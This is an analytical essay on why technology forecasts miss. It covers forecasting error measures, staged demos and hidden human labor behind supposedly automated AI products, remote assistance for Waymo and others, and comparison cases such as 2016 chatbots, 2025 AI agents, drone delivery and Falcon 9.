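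Suppose a company has annualized revenue of $100 million, and over the next year it grows to $480 million. That is growth of 14 percent a month. Two forecasters expect it to double or triple:

| Assumption | Forecast | Level error | Company reaches the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | $200 million | 2.4 | 6.7 months early |
| Tripling | $300 million | 1.6 | 3.6 months early |

A third forecaster sees revenue rise by $14 million in the first month and adds that amount for every month of the year. She gets $268 million, nearly triple the starting revenue, without assuming anything about annual growth.

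An outdated starting figure increases the error. If the company was already growing at this rate, its revenue four months earlier was $59 million. A forecaster who triples that figure predicts $178 million, a level error of 2.7.

The AI Digest's respondents may not have been extrapolating linearly. Many expected doubling or tripling, which is compound growth at too low a rate. The true figure for the end of 2024 was 36 percent above the outdated August figure on their form. Growth of 36 percent in four months compounds to about 2.5-fold in a year, so doubling or tripling was a fair reading of the recent trend, but growth then sped up.

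A forecaster who learns from such a miss can easily overcorrect. If she expects the company in the example to grow 4.8-fold again, she forecasts revenue of $2.3 billion for the second year. If revenue only doubles, to $960 million, her level error is 0.42.

### Is Amara's law true?

Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization, is credited with the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People often repeat it to explain missed dates, but they rarely say how long the short run lasts. Unless they do, any overestimate can be assigned to the short run and any underestimate to the long run, so nothing could refute the saying.

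Testing the law requires forecasts of the same quantity at two horizons fixed in advance, such as two years and ten. If the law holds, the level error will be below 1 after two years, meaning the forecasts were too high, and above 1 after ten, meaning they were too low.

The planning fallacy and straight-line thinking together would produce forecasts that are too high at first and too low later. Suppose a technology's use starts at 1 and grows by 50 percent a year, while a forecaster expects it to rise by 1.5 every year. For year one she forecasts 2.5 and the true figure is 1.5. Her forecast is still too high in year five, at 8.5 against 7.6, but too low in year six, at 10 against 11.4. For year ten she forecasts 16 and the true figure is 58. With straight-line thinking alone, she would get the first year's growth right, extend it in a straight line, and be too low from the second year on.

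Sales of chatbots contradict the short-run half of Amara's law. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was 3.7 times what it had projected two years earlier, and the forecasts of the AI Digest's respondents were too low by nearly half only a year ahead. The law therefore has exceptions, although OpenAI's forecast for late 2026 was too high. But the law is about the effects of technology, and revenue is only one of them. Programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time when it actually slowed them down, as the law would predict for the short run.

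Driverless cars fit the short-run half of the claim well. Nobody can yet check the long-run half for driverless cars or ChatGPT, because most long-range forecasts of driverless cars' share of traffic are for 2030 or later, and ChatGPT is four years old.

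## Staged demonstrations and hidden human labor

Even a forecaster with good judgment and no financial stake will get the date wrong if the machine she saw was less capable than it looked. In a staged demonstration, a company makes a system appear more capable or autonomous than it is. It can edit or script a video, have a hidden person steer the machine, or sell a service as automated when people do the work. Many companies also employ people who step in when a machine gets stuck, which is ordinary support if customers and investors know about it.

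| Case | What outsiders could not see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driving video, 2016 | Test runs in which drivers took over | A Tesla engineer described them under oath |
| Google's Gemini video, 2023 | Still images and typed prompts | Google confirmed them |
| Tesla's Optimus robots, 2024 | Remote operators | Tesla disclosed them only in part |
| 1X's Neo robot, 2025 | Little of importance | 1X openly acknowledged its operators |
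| Nate's shopping app | Workers completing purchases | Criminal and civil charges |
| Presto's drive-through ordering | Workers abroad entering orders | Settled with the regulator |
| Amazon's Just Walk Out stores | How many purchases people reviewed | Amazon disputes the reported figure |
| Builder.ai's app-building service | True revenue | Company cut its figures; former staff dispute the claim of fake AI |
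| Waymo's taxis | How often helpers advise the cars | Waymo acknowledges the help but withholds its frequency |

### Edited videos

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving through Silicon Valley. It opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. In January 2023 Reuters reported sworn testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He also said Tesla had wanted to show what it could build, not what customers could buy at the time. Tesla did not respond to Reuters and settled the lawsuit in 2024.

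In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene Gemini appears to recognize rock, paper, scissors from a few gestures, but the real prompt showed all three gestures together and included a hint that they were a game. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had shortened the answers and reduced delays. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had made the video to inspire developers.

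Anyone who took either video at face value would have been too optimistic, but by very different amounts. ChatGPT subscribers could talk to a model about live video from their phones a year after Google's video, while Tesla owners still have to supervise their cars ten years after Tesla's.

### Robots with remote operators

In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand moving at the edge of the picture, and Musk then added that the robot could not yet do this on its own. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, and Bloomberg reported that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. A voice from one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, but people who saw only clips of the event had little way to know this.

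1X, a robotics company founded in Norway, was more open about its use of human operators. In October 2025 it began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 home robot. It told buyers that remote staff would operate Neo for chores it had not learned, and that recordings of this work would help train it. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried Neo did not see it do anything without an operator.

In January 2026 Brooks complained more broadly that humanoid companies' videos show robots handling objects without an operator, but all their in-person demonstrations of such work use one. A company filming a video can try again after a failure, which it cannot do in front of an audience. A robot that succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). A genuine, unedited video of that success can still make the robot seem more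 reliable than it is.

### People behind an automated service

Nate was an app that promised to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the April 2025 charges against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger. He raised more than $40 million from investors, telling them that the app worked without people except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. They also accuse Saniger of telling employees to keep the automation rate secret and of falsely calling it a trade secret.

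These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent. When The Information reported in 2022 that people were handling most of the purchases, the company called doubts about its technology baseless.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, the company said the system took more than 95 percent of orders without human intervention. A few months later, Presto disclosed in a filing that people helped with about 70 percent of orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of orders placed through Presto's own version of the technology. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) reports that the first version needed a person to enter every order.

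One of Presto's published measures gave the share of orders completed "without restaurant staff intervention", as Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains, so it did not account for the workers abroad. Perera's *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (2025) reports that Presto settled the case in January 2025 without paying a penalty. Because of the settlement, no court tested the SEC's findings.

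Amazon's Just Walk Out stores use cameras and shelf sensors to charge shoppers who leave without going to a checkout. The Information reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50, and that about 1,000 workers in India were involved. Amazon said this was inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labeled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits, but it didn't give a percentage.

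Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, said AI helped it build apps quickly and cheaply. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that human engineers did much of the work the company credited to AI. The company collapsed in 2025, after a lender seized $37 million of its cash. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai had cut its figure for 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. A story then spread that 700 engineers in India had posed as its AI. Former employees told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that this was false, and that the company had openly used developers to build customers' apps while a small team worked on real AI tools. The evidence that Builder.ai overstated its revenue is much stronger than the evidence that it faked its AI.

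Regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a group of such cases in 2024 and has brought more since. Law firms' counts of these cases differ. Holland & Knight (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, while DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 between 2024 and May 2026.

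Few of the best-known cases have led to a conviction. One exception is Kubient, an advertising company that claimed its AI had prevented far more fraud than competing products, when the AI had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Enforcement also comes too late to help most forecasters. According to the SEC, Presto's misleading statements began in November 2021, more than three years before the settlement.

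### What Waymo's helpers do

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance, in which people at a distance help a machine presented as autonomous. Aurora (2026) replied that its staff can only advise its trucks, not drive them. Tesla's helpers, however, can take control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

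Waymo's helpers cannot steer, brake or accelerate in normal service. They wait in a pool to answer requests from the cars, such as checking whether a cabin is clean or suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject the suggestion. The one exception in Waymo's letter to Markey is that a specially trained team could prompt a car stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but the team had used this tool only in training. The same team deals with collisions, the police and towing.

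Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio includes cars that are parked or charging. If half the fleet were on the road, there would be one helper for about every 21 cars in use. The figure also predates most of Waymo's 2026 expansion, and cars in new cities may need more help.

Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used less than two minutes of a helper's time, including time spent waiting for requests. At $30 an hour, that would cost about 90 cents a ride. Remote assistance may once have been a serious expense, but on these figures it is now a small one.

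One helper for every 43 cars could be enough even if the cars needed help very often, so the staffing figures don't show how often they do. Brooks says they are believed to need it every few miles. Waymo's cars were driving 4 million miles a week, so a request every three miles would leave the helpers 32 seconds for each, and Waymo says an exchange usually takes only seconds.

All seven companies refused to say how often their helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It added that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' abilities, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. These points are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check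 them. Nate's founder allegedly also called his automation rate a trade secret. Investors cannot tell from that claim alone whether a company's numbers are good or terrible.

An incident in Austin shows that the helpers affect how the cars behave. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car there stopped for a school bus and sent a helper a request to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Markey's office asked whether the helper had an American driver's license, since half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines. The NTSB placed this helper in Michigan, so working overseas was not the cause.

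The other incident was a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm. So many cars asked at once that replies were slow. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. A ratio of helpers to cars that is adequate on an ordinary day can be too low when many cars have the same problem at once.

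Brooks's objection covers more than these helpers. In July 2026 he counted three groups of people behind Waymo's cars: customer agents, the helpers who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who go to the cars for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. He contrasted this with warehouse robots from his own company, Robust.AI, which have no remote operators. However, the customer's staff work among those robots and can take hold of and redirect them, so the robots have human help too.

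### What hidden help does to a forecast

People who don't know about the human help overestimate what a machine can do now and extrapolate from that overestimate. Suppose a restaurant chain will buy an ordering system when only one order in 200 needs a person, and the share of orders needing one halves every year. A forecaster who believes Presto's figure of 95 percent starts with 5 percent of orders needing help and expects the system to be ready in 3.3 years. If people really help with 70 percent of orders, it will take 7.1 years. Her forecast is almost four years too early, even though she has the rate of improvement right.

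Hidden labor can also make a system appear to improve faster than it does. If a company hires more workers behind the scenes as its orders grow, the machine will seem to outsiders to handle more work every month.

The amount of human help also determines whether the business can grow. In a hypothetical example, two companies run delivery robots, and each robot makes two deliveries an hour. A helper costs $30 an hour, and the robots' other costs are $4 per delivery. A human courier would charge $8 per delivery.

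- The first company needs one helper for every two robots. That adds $7.50 to each delivery, for a total of $11.50. A fleet of 10,000 robots would need 5,000 helpers on duty.
- The second company needs one helper for every forty. That adds about 38 cents, for a total of $4.38. The same fleet would need 250 helpers.

The first company can match the courier's price only by losing money on every delivery, so its service will probably stay small until its robots need less human help. The two companies' robots look the same on the sidewalk, so a forecaster who sees only the robots would expect both services to spread.

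Concealment mostly affects forecasts by outsiders. Engineers and executives with access to the real figures also gave dates for driverless cars that were much too early, so staged demonstrations can't explain their errors.

### Human support as a first stage

Developers have good reasons to use people at the start. Researchers who study how people use computers have long run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, so they can learn what users want before anyone builds the machine. In a commercial product, human helpers let a company launch before the product is reliable enough to work alone, and their corrections can become training data. Aurora records its remote sessions to improve its product, and 1X plans to learn from the chores its operators do.

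Robot companies may have to launch with human helpers, because a company that waited for very high reliability might never earn anything. In the slides *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) estimates that a robot needs more than ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine.

This defense works only if the company is honest about the help, and it is much stronger if the machine needs less help over time. Presto's system improved to the point where people entered about 70 percent of orders instead of all of them, but the company told investors it had eliminated human order taking. 1X told customers about the operators before taking payment, but it has not yet shown how quickly the robots will manage without them.

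### What companies could disclose

Outsiders could judge a machine much better if they knew how much human time it uses. One helper can support at most forty machines if each needs 1.5 minutes of help per hour of operation, but only two if each needs 30 minutes. For the figure to be useful, companies would have to calculate it for machines in operation, not the whole fleet, and include the time of everyone who helps.

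Estimates of the human labor behind driverless cars depend heavily on what is counted. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car. Cruise said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that people were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. All three figures can be true, because the first includes many staff who never advise a car. Regulation can also affect the ratio. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, so a Chinese company's staffing may have reflected the law more than its technology.

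Companies should count every request that a person answers in the intervention rate, and report how many of those answers changed what the machine did. For demonstrations, a company could publish unedited recordings of all its attempts at a task, including the failures, and say whether anyone was operating the machine. Such disclosures matter more for humanoid robots than for chatbots, because few people can test a robot themselves, while anyone who doubts a chatbot video can soon try the product.

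California's April 2026 rules require companies to disclose some of this information. Instead of disengagements, they must report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, and how long it was stuck. They don't have to report stops where the car gets moving again after a helper's advice, so the reports will not show how often Waymo's helpers step in.

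## Cases that separate the explanations

Driverless cars and chatbots differ in how much harm an error does, how easily people can catch it, what permits and equipment they need, and how much their makers gain from predicting an early date. So comparing them cannot show which difference explains the errors in their forecasts. It is more useful to compare technologies that share only some of these features.

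### The chatbots of 2016

In April 2016 Facebook let outside companies put chatbots on its Messenger service, which had more than 900 million users according to Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was promoting a similar plan, "Conversations as a Platform", for products from Skype to search. Enthusiasts expected people to message a bot instead of opening an app. Dice's *It's 2018, and Chatbots Might Face Adoption Issues* describes the hope that companies would no longer need dozens of costly customer service staff.

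MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* cites a report that Facebook's Messenger bots fulfilled only 30 percent of requests without a person stepping in. According to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*, the clothing company Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, gave up on its bot in early 2017 and went back to email. Dice's *Bots* reports that David Marcus, who ran Messenger, had by then conceded that bots were not yet good enough to replace ordinary apps.

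Of the proposed explanations, only the sellers' incentives fit the chatbot case, since Facebook and Microsoft both wanted developers to build on their platforms. A mistake such as a bungled flower order does little damage, and the customer notices it at once. Companies needed no permit to use the bots, customers already had Messenger on their phones, and no union opposed them.

A simpler explanation is that the technology did not exist yet. Suppose a bot saves a customer two minutes when it works and wastes two when it fails. It is worth trying only if it succeeds more than half the time, a very low threshold compared with driving. At a 30 percent success rate, the customer loses an average of 48 seconds per attempt. The reliability formula does predict failure, but forecasters of driverless cars went wrong because a good success rate was still not good enough, whereas the bots' success rate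 in 2016 was plainly bad, as anyone could find out by using one. A columnist in Fortune (2016) tried a weather bot called Poncho in the week of the launch, found that it could not work out a user's location from a map pin, and predicted a swift backlash followed by quiet improvement.

Two later events support this explanation. The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) reported that Facebook moved away from AI after the high failure rate, and that the bots then started to work. Its main source ran a company that sold bots, so he was not neutral. In 2022, ChatGPT spread quickly on the same phones and computers. The barriers to deployment had changed little by then, but the models had become far better.

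Missing capability is only part of the explanation. Mumbrella's *Chatbots were the next big thing in 2016* notes that the predicted shift away from apps never came. Better models have since made the 2016 forecast about conversation come true, but the shift away from apps still hasn't happened four years after ChatGPT's release. Tapping a button is often quicker than typing a sentence, and a company with a popular app has little reason to send its customers elsewhere.

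### The year of the agent

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the year "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce (Axios, *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you*, 2025). Other executives hedged less. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called agents "the new digital workforce" (Fortune, 2025). Marc Benioff of Salesforce said that current chief executives would probably be the last to manage only humans (Axios, *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value*, 2025). OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, more specifically promised that ChatGPT would soon fill out forms and book restaurants, "no question" (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025).

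OpenAI released Operator, its first agent, two days after Weil's interview, and followed it in July with ChatGPT Agent. The Information reports that ChatGPT Agent peaked at about 4 million weekly users, all paying subscribers, and fell below 1 million within a few months. OpenAI had wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it, which at the time meant 68 million of 680 million people, so even at the peak the level error was about 0.06. The goal was also nearly twice the number of paying subscribers, so OpenAI must have expected to offer the agent to free users. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

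Businesses were cautious too. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, 23 percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling up AI agents somewhere, but no more than 10 percent said so for any single department, according to PPC Land.

Coding agents did well in the same year. OpenAI and Anthropic sold both kinds of agent, built them on similar models, needed no permits for either and had the same reasons to promote both. Regulation, incentives and labor resistance therefore cannot explain why only coding agents spread.

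The time it takes to check an agent's work might explain why agents are used for some tasks and not others. Suppose that booking a table takes two minutes and watching an agent do it takes one and a half. The agent then has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to be worth using. If reviewing a change to a program takes 30 minutes and writing it takes four hours, a coding agent is worth using at any success rate above 12.5 percent. The agent's speed also matters. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes on a failed attempt to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

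Another reason for ChatGPT Agent's decline is that people did not quite know what to do with it, as a person familiar with the product told The Information. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some did not know it existed. None of the usual explanations covers this problem. Programmers never had trouble finding a use, because they already had a list of bugs to fix.

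By late 2026 agents had many more users, though coding still dominated. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for office tasks, had a combined 10 million weekly users in July, about 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Codex alone had roughly 8 million a few days earlier, and more than a million people were using it for work other than software. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, fastest among people who were not developers. Use was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and less even elsewhere. The study uses OpenAI's own data, and most of its authors work there.

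Surveys of companies give mixed results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's survey from May and June, found that 40 percent of respondents at large companies were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. The share who saw any effect of AI on operating profit also stayed the same, at 37 percent. *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents said their companies had agents in production, but only 20 percent said their companies used them broadly and consistently. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that most organizations still limit what agents may do by themselves.

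In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction. Even so, 39 percent of respondents in 2026 expected cuts in the following year.

Altman's forecast was therefore about right for programming and at least a year too early for most other work. Karpathy thinks the error is larger and has said "the Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate name.

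### Drone delivery

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, unveiled the company's delivery drones on television in December 2013. He thought they were at least four or five years away (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*). Amazon made its first regular deliveries to American customers nine years later, in December 2022, which is a timing error of four years against the five-year estimate. But Bezos said "at least", so strictly he gave an earliest date, as Brooks does, and his forecast was not too early. Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, made a firmer forecast in June 2019, when he promised drone deliveries within months, but they took 42 months.

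American rules slowed drone delivery. The Federal Aviation Administration generally required operators to keep a drone in sight, and companies needed exemptions to fly farther. Yet Wing, a sister company of Waymo, began delivering to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia, in October 2019. Home delivery was therefore possible under the rules in the period Wilke had in mind, so much of Amazon's delay must have had other causes.

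In Rwanda, drones arrived sooner than Bezos had expected. The American company Zipline began flying blood to hospitals there in October 2016, with the government as its customer. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues later estimated that the drones delivered blood 79 to 98 minutes faster than road vehicles. Hospital staff wait for the package at a known spot, the roads are slow, and a patient's life may depend on the delivery. Drones have none of these advantages when they deliver toothpaste in suburban Texas. In Shenzhen, the Chinese company Meituan has flown meals since 2021, often to fixed kiosks where customers collect them, which avoids having to land in gardens.

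The cargo seems to have mattered at least as much as the country, but the two are hard to separate. Rwanda had both a more valuable cargo and a supportive regulator, and nobody has tried delivering toothpaste there on the same scale.

Amazon's drone delivery service is still small. *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), an article on the company's own site, reported in August that the service operated from 11 American sites and made thousands of deliveries a day. Amazon delivers billions of packages a year in the United States, so drones carry far fewer than one in a thousand. The company planned to expand the service sixfold, to nearly 500 cities and towns, by the end of 2026. If new sites served as many towns as the old ones, Amazon would have to open about 55 in four and a half months, or one every two and a half days. It could need fewer,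 because sites near large cities may cover more towns.

Uber and Zipline have an even more ambitious target of one million drone deliveries a day, as Chen (2026) reports in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*. Popular AI (2026), in *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day*, gives the deadline as the end of 2029. A network making 10,000 deliveries a day in August 2026 would have to double every six months to meet that target, slightly faster than Waymo's rides grew between 2024 and 2026. Popular AI argues that finding a safe place to leave the food is now harder than flying it. Mogg (2026), in *Delivery Drone Services Are Taking Off, But Major Challenges Still Exist*, argues that drone delivery is still worth trying because drones fly over the traffic that delays human drivers.

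### A physical technology that spread quickly

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is expensive to lose, impossible to correct by hand in flight and subject to government licensing. Brooks calculates that its launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, but he compares running totals. Annual launches rose from 18 in 2017 to 165 in 2025, or about 32 percent a year, which is still remarkably fast for a large machine.

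Falcon 9 differs from the driverless car in two ways that probably matter. By the start of 2018, SpaceX had already reused boosters on five launches, so it had completed the hardest technical step. SpaceX was also its own customer for about half the launches, mostly to carry satellites for its Starlink internet service, so it did not have to wait for other customers to reorganize anything.

Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, had the same regulator and an equally enthusiastic chief executive. Brooks's forecasts for it were well below the company's, but even they were too optimistic, and in January 2026 it had still not reached orbit. As with the two kinds of agent, the same company had one product that spread quickly and another that was late, and the one that spread quickly already worked.

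Falcon 9 is a weak case of underprediction, because Brooks was surprised by the number of launches but had not forecast how many there would be. Ukraine's drone production can be compared with an earlier figure. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that the country would make a million drones in 2024, and he later put the year's output at 2.2 million. Wartime governments may exaggerate their output, and people steered most of these drones. But a machine that costs a few hundred dollars can fail often and still be worth using, and a government at war can approve it quickly.

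### Comparing the seven cases

The table rates each case on the six explanations. Ratings with "over" in brackets are reasons to expect overprediction. The other ratings are not, so underprediction counts as agreement with them. "Vendor stake" refers to whether the forecaster stood to gain from the forecast.

| Case | Error cost | Checking | Approval | Complements | Organized resistance | Vendor stake | Observed |
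|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2016 | Low | Easy | None | In place | None | High (over) | Over |
| General agents, 2025 | Medium (over) | Hard (over) | None | Missing (over) | Little | High (over) | Over |
| Amazon's drones | High (over) | Hard (over) | Needed (over) | Missing (over) | Little | High (over) | Over |
| Driverless cars | High (over) | Hard (over) | Needed (over) | Missing (over) | Some (over) | High (over) | Over |
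| Falcon 9 | High (over) | Hard (over) | Needed (over) | In place | None | None | Under |
| ChatGPT's first week | Low | Easy | None | In place | Little | Low | Under |
| Coding tools, 2025 revenue | Low | Easy | None | In place | Little | None | Under |
| **Cases matched** | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | |

Someone who expected overprediction every time would also have been right in four cases, so approval and organized resistance add nothing here.

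Vendor stake fits every forecast in the table, but that fit depends on which forecasts were included. The overpredictions are mostly company promises, while the underpredictions come from a roboticist, office bets and a survey of outsiders. Replacing the survey with Anthropic's revenue projection for 2025, which was also much too low, would break the pattern. So would counting OpenAI's employees as interested parties because they owned shares. Independent researchers also expected driverless cars too soon.

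The score for the complements explanation depends on hindsight. In January 2025 a reasonable person might have thought that an agent with a browser, an email account and a credit card had everything it needed. It only became obvious that something was missing after ChatGPT Agent lost its users. If that one rating changed, the complements explanation would match five cases.

Error cost and checking have the same pattern in every row, so the table cannot separate these two explanations. Comparing the two kinds of agent helps a little more, because they differed most in how easily a user could check the work and undo a mistake.

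Seven cases are also very few. If someone assigned ratings by tossing a coin, an explanation would match at least six of the seven about 6 percent of the time. If they rated six explanations independently this way, at least one would do that well about 32 percent of the time.

### Did the product already work?

The outcomes of all seven cases also match whether a product already did the promised job when the forecast was made. ChatGPT, coding assistants and Falcon 9 already did, while the chatbots of 2016, the agents of January 2025, Amazon's drones in 2013 and the driverless cars of the 2010s did not. This is easier to judge in advance than most of the ratings, because a forecaster can often try the product or ask for its success rate.

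Forecasts can still be too high when a technology already works. Carbon-capture plants were running in 2022, yet the forecasts for them were far too high. Waymo's taxis work, but the company will probably miss its target of a million rides a week. The question of whether a technology already works was, too, devised by someone who knew how the seven cases had turned out.

The forecasts also differed in what they claimed. OpenAI's employees guessed a number for a particular week, while the enthusiasts of 2016 mostly described a future without giving dates. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce. A strict scorer could count his forecast as correct because of coding agents, and Bezos's as correct because it included the words "at least". That would leave only two clear overpredictions in the table.
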